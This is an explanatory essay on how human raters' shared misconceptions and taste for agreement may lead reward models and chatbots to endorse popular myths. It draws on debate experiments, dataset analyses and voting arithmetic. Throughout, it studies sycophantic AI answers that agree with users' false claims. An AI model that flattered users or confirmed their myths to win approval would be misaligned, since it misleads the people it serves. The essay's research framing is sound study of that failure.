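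Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues conclude that people value accuracy in principle but are drawn to confident, attractive answers when they choose. If so, raters may prefer an answer they know is false, even when there is no user to side with. They might simply dislike an uninformative answer. That applies less to popular myths, because a good correction is also informative. A rater choosing between "you may develop arthritis" and "nothing in particular happens" has two informative answers, unlike a rater choosing between an invented news story and an apology.

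Persuasion can also work on people who have no earlier belief about the question. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about fictional mysteries. Changes in how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average.

An effect of that size would matter most when raters were otherwise evenly divided. Persuasion should also help corrections and myths about equally if the model writes both equally well.

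### Judges who stated their beliefs first

Other experiments recorded what people thought before an AI system tried to convince them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptics. Each judge read a factual claim about the disease and said whether it was true and how confident they were. In 448 sessions, a single AI adviser then argued that the claim was true or that it was false, and the judge could ask it questions before giving a final verdict. The researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to reference sources as the adviser, and had it argue for the wrong side about half the time.

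The table gives the percentage of sessions that ended with a correct verdict. Readers can use it to compare the effect of the judge's starting opinion with the effect of the adviser's argument.

| Judge's first verdict | Adviser argued for the truth | Adviser argued for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 49% |
| Wrong | 75% | 19% |

The side the adviser argued for mattered more than the judge's starting opinion. Among judges who started out wrong, 75 percent ended up right after hearing the case for the truth, compared with 19 percent after hearing the case for the falsehood. The starting opinion also mattered, particularly when the adviser argued for the falsehood, where 81 percent of the judges who started out wrong ended up wrong, compared with 51 percent of those who started out right.

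This suggests that persuasion alone can produce many wrong judgements, and that an existing mistake makes them much more common. But some first verdicts may have been guesses rather than beliefs. Many people would have to guess at the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical ones, which was one of those tested. The judges who started out wrong may also have had harder claims, which would make them more likely to end up wrong whatever they believed.

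Preference labelling differs from these sessions because the rater sees both answers. Rahman and colleagues ran another 448 sessions as debates, in which two AI systems argued opposite sides. The judges' confidence made a large difference in these debates. Judges who started out wrong ended up right only 33 percent of the time if they rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100, compared with 50 percent if they were moderately confident and 62 percent if they were below 40, although the percentages imply that this last group covers only about 13 sessions. Judges who started out right and confident ended up right 87 percent of the time.

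After confident judges read both sides, about two-thirds of those who were wrong at first stayed wrong, while 13 percent of the others became wrong. This is fairly good evidence that people can hold on to a firm false opinion even after comparing it directly with the truth. The least confident judges were the easiest to correct, which fits the difference between raters who believe a myth and those who have no settled view.

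A larger experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) separated people's general beliefs from the specific claims they had to judge. Participants first chose between two broad statements about a scientific or technical subject, then between two specific ones. They then read AI-written arguments about the specific statements and chose again. For example, the broad statements were about whether humans had managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft, and the specific ones were about US policy on supersonic passenger flights. The experiments had 507 participants in total, who were told not to consult outside sources.

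After an exchange with a single adviser, 34 percent of people with a false general belief chose the correct specific statement, compared with 58 percent of those with a true one. Before reading a debate, 20 percent of those with a false belief chose correctly, compared with 62 percent of the others. After reading it, the figures were 44 and 70 percent. Reading both sides narrowed the gap from 42 points to 26 but did not close it.

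The single adviser made people with false beliefs much more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 74 out of 100, while the share who were right fell from 38 to 34 percent. This matters for the second cause because raters who have just read a confident answer may feel well informed when they are not.

The groups contained between 32 and 48 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The improvement from debate was statistically clear across all its judges, but not among just those with false beliefs. Carro and colleagues also chose subjects that most people know little about, such as synthetic mirror-image molecules, so that the correct answers would not be obvious. People may hold much more firmly to a warning they learned from their family than to a guess about exascale computing.

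Judges in both experiments had to say which claim was true. A rater usually has to say which answer is better, so tone, thoroughness and sympathy for the user can also influence the choice. The experiments had no user to side with, so they help compare belief with persuasion but can't measure the effect of politeness.

Research on everyday arguments comes closer to measuring what people think of an answer's quality. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) measured each participant's belief in eight claims and then how persuasive the participant found arguments about them. Prior beliefs influenced perceived quality more than the quality of the arguments did. FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication, also led by Deans-Browne, in which participants again preferred arguments that matched their beliefs.

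This is the clearest sign that believing something makes an argument for it seem better, not just more likely to be true. But the arguments were about disputable political questions, according to PsyPost's *people struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. People may defend a political position because it is part of who they are. Hardly anyone feels that way about a belief about knuckle-cracking, so the effect could well be smaller for ordinary factual myths.

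Chatbot users can also be raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. If the user believes a myth and one answer corrects it, the user is judging a correction of their own mistake. The answer that repeats the myth is also the one that agrees with the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rathje and others in which people rated agreeable chatbot answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. Hired raters who judge other people's conversations are less likely to take a correction personally.

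None of these studies measured both whether raters believed a myth and which chatbot answer those same raters preferred on it. Sharma and colleagues' experiment would need only modest changes to do so. Workers could take a quiz a week or two earlier that mixed the misconceptions with true statements, so that its purpose wasn't obvious. The researchers could polish both answers equally and phrase half the prompts as neutral questions. If believers then chose the myth much more often than other workers on the neutral questions, their misconceptions would be the most likely explanation. If the two groups chose it equally often, the way the answers were written would be a more likely explanation.

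## What large preference datasets reward

Raters may behave differently in ordinary conversations than in staged tests, where researchers show them a myth. Reward models learn from ordinary conversations, most of which have nothing to do with myths. Researchers can check for a difference because several large sets of preference labels are public, including HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), which Anthropic released in 2022.

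### What predicts a rater's choice

Sharma and colleagues, who ran the 266-misconception test, also examined what distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones in 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful, polite and authoritative they were. One feature was how well an answer matched the beliefs, biases and preferences the user had stated or implied.

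They then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. Each feature scores +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are tied. The regression multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results to get *z*, and calculates the probability that the rater chose A as 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Each fitted weight estimates how much its feature counts when all the others are equal.

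Using a short list of general qualities, the regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of raters' choices on held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. That is almost as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset, which predicted about 72 percent.

No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, even when the team left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features. Authoritativeness was sometimes stronger. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

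These two preferences conflict when a user states a myth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that matching the user's belief raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50 to 56 percent, and being more truthful raises it from 50 to 54 percent. An answer that confirms the myth would then beat one that corrects it 52 percent of the time. If the two effects were swapped, the correction would win 52 percent of the time.

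Even this calculation assumes too much, because the regression gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. If raters rewarded agreement only with users who were right, the weight would still be positive. The feature also covers users' preferences, not only their beliefs, and raters should prefer an answer that follows a request for a vegetarian recipe over one that ignores it.

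### Asking first whether the user was right

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, dealt with this problem by checking the user's claim before looking at the answers. The Meta team analysed HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (from a public website where people compare chatbots) and Community Alignment (collected by Meta in five countries). They sampled up to 50,000 interactions from each and kept about 42,000 in which the user made at least one claim.

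A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other categories. (The team's example of an invalid claim is that the Great Wall of China is visible from space.) The model then rated each answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it.

The main measure is how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, they chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a margin of +10.6 points. The other pairs were ties.

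| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid, any subject, from a user open to disagreement | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

Raters favored agreement, but often most strongly where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. They add that a model trained on many valid claims could still learn to associate agreement with reward, and so agree with users who are wrong.

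Ties, where neither answer was more agreeable, make the datasets look more different than they are. With ties excluded, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment.

The team also counted the pairs in which exactly one answer agreed with something it should have challenged. In Chatbot Arena, voters chose that answer in 10.9 percent of all pairs and rejected it in 8.8 percent. The figures for HH-RLHF were 8.8 and 6.4 percent, and the two figures for Community Alignment were almost equal. Raters also disliked answers that wrongly challenged the user. Chatbot Arena voters rejected such answers in 6.3 percent of pairs and chose them in 2.2 percent. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of chatbots that contradict users who are right.

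These figures depend on the grader. When three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, the grading system matched their majority view on 275. In the other 24, the system flagged agreement that most of the researchers found acceptable. Two other language models regraded many of the pairs, and both gave a positive overall margin in all three datasets. But one matched the original grader on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the two tied, only 54 percent of the time, and the other only 61 percent. The overall margins are therefore more reliable than the figures for small groups of claims, some of which may rest on little more than 100 pairs. With so few pairs, chance alone could shift a margin by more than 10 points.

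### Invalid factual claims

The claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is an invalid factual claim. For this category, an appendix gives a margin only for Community Alignment's American annotators. They chose the more agreeable answer in 29.3 percent of 375 pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.2 percent, a margin of +10.1 percentage points. Their margin on valid factual claims was +3.4 points.

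Ties in agreeableness account for most of this difference, which seems to contradict the general pattern. The two answers were equally agreeable in 80 percent of pairs when the user's claim was valid, compared with 52 percent when it was invalid. Among the remaining pairs, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time when the claim was valid and 60 percent when it was invalid. So they favoured agreement almost equally in both cases. If they had recognised the invalid claims and cared mainly about accuracy, they should have favoured the less agreeable answer to those claims.

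The small sample is one of two reasons to be cautious about this result. Each annotator chose one answer out of four, and the researchers turned each choice into three pairs, so the 375 pairs come from only 125 choices. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. If the three pairs from each choice amount to a single observation, it would be about 12 points, and the true difference could be zero.

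A more agreeable answer also doesn't have to confirm the myth. On the seven-step scale, a gentle correction counts as more agreeable than a blunt one. An annotator who preferred "That's a common belief, but studies haven't found a link" to "No, that's false" would add to the positive margin even though both answers are correct. The count of inappropriate agreement avoids this problem, but the team reports it only for whole datasets.

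The published tables have no matching row for HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena. The nearest figures cover all kinds of invalid claims from users who seemed open to disagreement. The margin for these claims was +6.7 in HH-RLHF and −3.5 in Chatbot Arena. Most of the graded examples in both datasets contain factual claims, so these margins probably reflect many factual errors, but it isn't clear how many were popular myths.

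### The author-coupling conjecture

Shapira and colleagues call it self-agreement when a rater shares the user's mistake and so chooses the answer that matches their own belief.

They argue that if self-agreement matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, an arrangement they call author-coupled labelling. Someone who writes "I know cracking my knuckles is giving me arthritis" presumably believes it, while a stranger rating the answers may not. They conjecture that reward models and chatbots trained on author-coupled labels are more sycophantic than those trained on independent raters' labels, though their main experiments don't test this.

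The reasoning is sound, but how much independent raters help depends on how common the mistake is. If a user who believes a myth rates the answers, the rater is certain to believe it. If 40 percent of people believe the myth, a randomly chosen rater has a 40 percent chance of believing it. But in the survey by Macdonald and colleagues, 93 percent of the general public accepted the learning styles myth, so choosing a rater at random would lower the chance by only 7 percentage points. Independent raters would therefore help most with unusual errors and least with widespread myths, which are also likely to be common in the training text.

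Coupling should also matter less on neutral questions. Someone who asks whether knuckle-cracking is harmful may be undecided, and could well be easier to persuade than a rater who has never thought to ask.

### Who wrote the prompts and who judged the answers

HH-RLHF is author-coupled, meaning that its raters judged answers to requests they had written themselves. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic asked crowdworkers to write to a model and request help with any task that could be done in text. At each step, the worker chose between two answers, and the conversation continued from there. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe these workers as judging answers as if they had written the requests, but by Bai and colleagues' account they actually had.

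The workers had reason to keep their conversations varied, so they may not have believed everything they typed. Their labels were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices in only about 63 percent of a sample of roughly 320 comparisons.

Chatbot Arena's users also rate answers to their own prompts, and they are more likely to mean what they write. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where anyone can type a prompt and read answers from two anonymous models. The user votes for one, calls it a tie or marks both as bad, and then learns which models wrote them. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes. The team set no common grading standard because it would have been hard to apply across so many people. They built the site to rank chatbots, not to train them, so the votes are more direct evidence of what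 users like than of what companies have paid raters to reward.

Community Alignment is harder to classify. The dataset, from Zhang, Milli and colleagues' *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people rated the answers, and at most one of them can have written the prompt. Those prompts account for at least 11 percent of the comparisons. The labelling is clearly independent for that part of the dataset, but this doesn't show who wrote the other prompts.

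The dataset also differs in the answers people saw. Zhang and colleagues had found that chatbots tend to give answers with similar values, so four samples from the same model often express one view. On average, only 15 percent of these sets of four included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. The researchers raised this to 60 percent by having a model write all four answers together and asking it for a range of values, and they used this method to collect Community Alignment.

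They were concerned with values, but the same limit applies to myths. A rater who is certain that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis can't reward a model for saying so if every answer corrects the myth. As models become more accurate, raters will see fewer answers that confirm popular myths, so their mistakes will have fewer chances to affect the labels.

### Whether the differences fit the conjecture

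The overall margins differ in the direction the conjecture predicts. They are +10.6 and +8.6 for the two author-coupled datasets, and +1.5 for Community Alignment, where at least some of the labelling was independent. But the more detailed results fit the conjecture much less well.

On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena and only +3.4 in HH-RLHF, even though people rated answers to their own prompts in both. In Chatbot Arena, the margin grew from +7.8 for claims that would do little harm if wrongly endorsed to +16.3 for claims that could do serious harm, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from +12.5 to +2.9. Coupling can't explain either difference between these datasets. When users made invalid claims but seemed open to disagreement, Chatbot Arena's margin was below Community Alignment's, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

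The gap between the datasets also appears on valid factual claims, where it is about 10 points. This gap fits the idea that raters like to see their own beliefs confirmed, but it doesn't involve misconceptions, and people who are right have good reason to prefer an answer that agrees with them.

Many other explanations are possible. Anthropic told its workers to reward only answers that were helpful and honest, while Chatbot Arena's users could vote for whatever they liked. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so a voter who chooses the better-written answer may also happen to choose the more agreeable one. Chatbot Arena also has the largest share of users who seem closed to disagreement.

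The datasets also differ in subject matter. Users made claims about themselves in 37 percent of the graded Community Alignment examples, compared with 13 percent in HH-RLHF and 10 percent in Chatbot Arena. Language doesn't seem to explain Community Alignment's small margin, which was still only +0.7 in English conversations alone.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three ways of collecting labels put people in different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick the answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about the values an answer expresses. This explanation seems at least as plausible as author-coupling (whether the rater wrote the prompt), and the three datasets differ in too many ways to separate the two explanations. A fair test would have both the prompt's writer and strangers rate the same pairs of answers.

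### Questions in which the user claims nothing

Both analyses test for agreement with the user, so they can easily miss a myth that only the rater believes. "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" contains no claim, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues' filter would remove it. Sharma and colleagues kept such questions, but if a rater chose the answer that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, their regression would show only that the rater picked the less truthful reply. It would show even this only if GPT-4 recognised the myth.

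Popular myths are also too rare in ordinary conversations to affect the averages much. Suppose that 1 percent of pairs offer a choice between confirming and correcting a myth, and that raters pick the myth 70 percent of the time. The 40-point margin on those pairs would add only 0.4 points to the margin for the whole dataset. The overall margins, small in Community Alignment and larger in HH-RLHF, are therefore weak evidence of whether raters favor myths.

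None of the three analysed datasets records what each rater believed about the facts in question. Author-coupled data offer an indirect clue, because a Chatbot Arena user who sincerely states a myth reveals their belief before voting. Chatbot Arena's margin of −3.5 is encouraging, since it suggests that people who say something false but are open to disagreement are, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the less agreeable answer.

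The Community Alignment dataset might offer better evidence, because annotators explained their choice in their own words for 44 percent of its annotations. Researchers could search these explanations for cases where an annotator rejected a correct answer because they thought it was false. For example, an annotator might have written, "this one is wrong, everyone knows cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis."

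## How many labels become one reward

One annotator who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis adds one label to a dataset that may hold hundreds of thousands. Whether the reward model scores the myth above the correct answer depends partly on how many other raters share the belief and how the company combines their judgements. It also depends on the model's biases from earlier training and its own errors.

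### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer has a score, *r*, and the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the same logistic curve that Sharma and colleagues used to predict raters' choices. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

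Training fits the scores to the labels. For each pair, the reward model's penalty is −log *p*, as in text prediction, but *p* is now the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If raters compare the same two answers many times and A wins a fraction *w* of the comparisons, the total penalty is lowest when A's score minus B's equals ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)), the log-odds of A winning. When A confirms a myth and B corrects it, this difference is the reward gap, and a positive gap favours the myth.

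### Guessers and believers

Some invented numbers show how different kinds of error affect the gap. Suppose that raters who know that cracking knuckles doesn't cause arthritis still choose the warning about arthritis 20 percent of the time, through carelessness or because it is better written. If the whole pool is like this, the gap is ln(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39, which puts the correction's reward well above the warning's.

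If 60 percent of these raters instead picked at random, the warning would win 38 percent of comparisons, and the gap would shrink to −0.49. More random raters would shrink the gap further but could never make it positive, because random picks only pull the win rate towards 50 percent.

Suppose instead that the 60 percent are believers, who choose the warning 90 percent of the time. The warning now wins 62 percent of comparisons (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20), and the gap is +0.49. The pool has the same number of unreliable raters as before, but their errors now favor the warning, so the reward model learns to score the myth higher. With only 30 percent believers, the warning wins 41 percent of comparisons and the gap is −0.36. The gap changes sign when believers make up about 43 percent of the pool.

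Collecting more labels reduces the effect of raters who guess, but if the raters believe the misconception, it only measures the wrong preference more precisely. With five labels, a pool in which 60 percent guess would still give the warning a majority 28 percent of the time, by luck. With 101 labels, this would happen less than 1 percent of the time. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result, that moderate noise in preference labels need not prevent a model from learning if the data are well structured.

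The 43 percent threshold depends on how strongly belief affects choice. If believers chose the warning only 70 percent of the time, they would have to make up 60 percent of the pool. If a good explanation persuaded most of them to choose the correction, no number of believers would be enough. The 39 percent or more who believed the knuckle myth in Kessler and Bachmann's survey come close to the threshold, but many believed it only mildly, so they would probably choose the warning less than 90 percent of the time. If raters resembled the general public in Macdonald and colleagues' survey, 93 percent would accept the learning styles myth, and the gap would be positive even if believers favoured the myth only 55 percent of the time.

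### Putting the question to a vote

If a company tries to remove errors by having five people judge each pair and keeping the majority's choice, the vote enlarges whatever lead one answer already has. In the pool with 60 percent believers, a majority of five picks the warning 72 percent of the time, and training on these majority labels raises the gap from +0.49 to about +0.93. In the pool with 60 percent guessers, the same vote reduces the warning's share from 38 to 28 percent.

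The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general rule in 1785. If each member of a jury is independently more likely than not to be right, a majority is more reliable than a single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. But if each member is more likely to be wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the jury grows. In the example, a panel of 25 would choose the warning about 89 percent of the time, and a panel of 101 more than 99 percent of the time.

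Having raters work alone doesn't prevent this, since the calculation already assumes that nobody confers, and the believers learned the myth years before they saw the answers. Training on all five labels separately would at least keep the gap at +0.49, because the 38 percent of choices that went to the correction would stay in the training data.

The table extends the example to other pools.

| Believers in the pool | Myth's win rate | Reward gap | Majority of five picks the myth | Gap after the vote | Chance that two raters agree |
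|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 | 6% | −2.79 | 68% |
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 | 33% | −0.69 | 52% |
| 43% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 62% | +0.49 | 72% | +0.93 | 53% |
| 93% | 85% | +1.74 | 97% | +3.62 | 75% |

### What agreement checks miss

Companies and researchers often judge the quality of labels by how well raters agree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that many methods of doing this assume each item has a single true label, which disagreement obscures. Questions about myths do have a true answer, but raters who believe the same myth can agree closely on a false one.

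The last column of the table shows when an agreement check would work. With 60 percent believers, two raters agree only 53 percent of the time, which is barely more than chance and would lead a careful company to take a second look. With 93 percent believers, they agree 75 percent of the time, more often than in a pool with no believers. So the check can catch a myth that divides the raters, but agreement is highest when nearly all of them accept the myth.

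Discarding every disputed pair could remove a large part of a dataset. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and found substantive disagreement over which answer was better in about 39 percent of them. Some projects filter individual labels instead. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five annotations for each answer and kept the three that agreed most closely. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) applied the same rule to comparisons and also removed pairs on which even the three closest annotations differed by more than two points.

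Filters like these remove careless work, but when a question involves a myth, they can also remove the raters who were right. When raters choose between two answers, at least three of any five labels match, so keeping three matching labels amounts to a majority vote. In the pool with 60 percent believers, 72 percent of the pairs would end up with three labels for arthritis and none for the correction, and the raters would look unanimous in the finished dataset. The effect would be less clear-cut in the HelpSteer datasets because annotators there gave graded scores, and the two-point rule would probably remove some contested myths altogether.

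The informed raters would be unlikely to lose their jobs over this. Myths are rare in ordinary conversations, so a rater who is right about knuckle-cracking disagrees with the majority on only a few pairs. The raters would be at greater risk if they were given a test made up largely of popular misconceptions and graded against the majority's answers.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar argument about stress. It suggests that raters who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction *f* of the labels come from people in this state, and the state changes their probability of choosing an answer by *δ*, that answer's overall win rate changes by *f* × *δ*. The same formula applies to the believers, where *f* is 0.6 and *δ* is 0.7, so the warning's win rate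 rises from 20 to 62 percent.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate the effect of similar judgements among raters who work together. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels carry about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. The average shift stays the same but becomes harder to measure. They chose these figures as illustrations, and they present the effect of stress as a hypothesis to test. The arithmetic holds for any influence that pushes many raters in the same direction.

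Their most useful observation for myths is that testing a reward model on held-out labels can't reveal raters' shared errors if the same pool produced those labels. Developers usually run this test, measuring how many of the labels the model predicts. In the pool with 60 percent believers, a reward model that always preferred the warning would match 62 percent of the labels on this pair, while one that always preferred the truth would match only 38 percent. A developer choosing between them by accuracy would therefore pick the model that prefers the warning over the truth.

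Reducing an error that raters share takes information they don't have, or a voting method designed to resist popular mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers some evidence that outside information helps. It reports that people who labelled without a language model to help with fact-checking and background knowledge produced worse preference data than people who had one, particularly on objective tasks. But the comparison covered preference data in general, not shared misconceptions specifically, and a language model may share people's errors on questions where both learned from the same folklore.

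### When the answers vary

The believer example treats every warning about arthritis as equally convincing, but a chatbot can write thousands of different warnings and corrections, some much better than others. Shapira and colleagues handle this with what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. For each prompt, they pair every answer that agrees with the user's false belief with every answer that corrects it. They convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average over the pairs, giving more weight to answers the base model writes more often.

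The calculation also works when the two groups are answers that confirm a myth and answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues state in Theorem 4 that the reward gap is positive exactly when the statistic is positive, provided that a single set of scores can account for all the raters' choices.

With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the penalty is lowest when the reward model's probability matches the raters' probability for every pair. The score difference for each pair then equals its log-odds. The statistic is the average log-odds over the mixed pairs, and the reward gap is the average score difference over the same pairs, so the two are equal.

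Shapira and colleagues prove that correcting answers can have a higher average reward than myth-confirming ones even when raters usually prefer the myth. Suppose that nine in ten myth-confirming answers say you may develop arthritis, and that each beats a correction 60 percent of the time. The tenth says that doctors will have to amputate your fingers, and it wins 1 percent of the time. The myth then wins 54 percent of comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the arthritis answers and −4.60 for the amputation answer, and their weighted average is −0.09, so the correcting answers have the higher average reward.

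Conversely, corrections could win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward if a few were so curt or confusing that raters almost never chose them. Counting how often raters choose the myth is a reasonable first check on a set of labels, but when a few answers are extremely bad, it can give the wrong result about whether myths or corrections have the higher average reward.

Real choices may not fit any single set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters' preferences form a cycle. One agreeing answer beats one correction 98 percent of the time, that correction beats a second correction 94 percent of the time, and the second correction beats the agreeing answer 64 percent of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle. In this case the mixed-pair statistic is about +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of about −0.07.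 A pool that mixes believers with informed raters could produce milder inconsistencies, because two groups that each fit the formula don't necessarily fit it when combined.

Theorem 5 limits the effect of a poor fit. Suppose the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs have an average error of *ε*, and all the probabilities lie between *δ* and 1 − *δ* (here *δ* is a cut-off, not a shift). The gap is then positive whenever the statistic exceeds *ε* / (*δ*(1 − *δ*)). For example, if the average error is two percentage points and all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent, this threshold is 0.22, so a statistic of +0.49 would still guarantee a positive gap.

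The statistic could also help distinguish a rater's myth from politeness towards users. Shapira and colleagues note that it can be positive for users on opposite sides of the same question if raters like responses that endorse each user's view, whereas a myth the raters share would favour the warning whichever side the user is on.

### Does the reward model copy its raters?

Theorem 4 describes a reward model that reproduces every preference of its raters. An actual reward model is trained on most pairs only once and has to generalise from them, which might allow it to avoid some of the raters' mistakes. Raters tend to favour truthful answers, so a reward model can predict many labels by scoring true answers higher. The labels that favour arthritis are exceptions. Suppose that 1 percent of pairs concern myths that win 62 percent of the time. A reward model that gave those myths a 20 percent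 chance of winning would raise its average penalty by 0.004, so training would push it only weakly to learn the exceptions.

Unfortunately, a rule that scores an answer higher when most people would think it true fits the labels even better. It predicts the raters' choices on both ordinary facts and myths, and a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has plenty of material to learn it from. The two rules rarely give different scores except on popular misconceptions.

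In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested how far a model can outperform its supervisor, using small models in place of fallible people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured how much of the gap the larger model closed between the small model's performance and what the larger model could achieve with correct labels. If the small model is right 60 percent of the time and the large one could reach 80 percent with correct labels, reaching 70 percent closes half the gap.

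On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the larger models usually recovered only about 10 percent and almost never more than 20. The larger models also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors, though they copied fewer as their size increased. When a model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted more of the supervisor's mistakes.

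These results are weaker evidence about human raters than the reward-model test might suggest, because the "correct" labels in that test were themselves human preferences. A larger model that recovered the whole gap would only have matched people, including any myths they rewarded. Burns and colleagues also warn that a large model may find a small model's errors unusually hard to imitate, while future models will probably have a detailed picture of human behavior and so may copy human errors more easily. This worry is greater for popular misconceptions, because they already appear many times in the text used to train today's models.

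Later research supports this. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises recent theory as showing that models inherit their supervisors' systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that reward models can appear to surpass a weak supervisor on one dataset but not on others. In one case, a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 comparisons was 0.33 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor on held-out pairs from that dataset, but 2.61 points less accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data. This happened even though the team used a training method that keeps the model close to its pretrained state, which improved transfer in most of their tests.

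*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a way to train a pretrained model on labels drawn from the model itself. The method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On TruthfulQA it matched training on the correct labels, and on Alpaca it clearly beat training on preference labels from human annotators. So a pretrained model probably contains much of the information needed to distinguish these myths from their corrections, whatever its raters believe. Some of the success on TruthfulQA may come from the form of its answers, since a crude classifier can separate many of the true answers from the false ones by counting negations.

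In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on data where truth competed with another feature. On statements from politicians and other public figures, most methods picked up political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when prompted for accuracy. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more prominent to a model than truth, though they did not test popular myths. If they are right about beliefs, a method that searches for the most natural way to divide the answers could find what people believe instead of what is true.

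This evidence suggests that a reward model is likely to learn a myth that many raters consistently reward, and might override one that appears in only a few labels. No experiment here varied how many raters believed a myth and then measured the reward gap, so the threshold between these two cases is a guess.

### What a reward model inherits from text

Developers usually start with a language model pretrained on a great deal of text, then train it on preference labels to make a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

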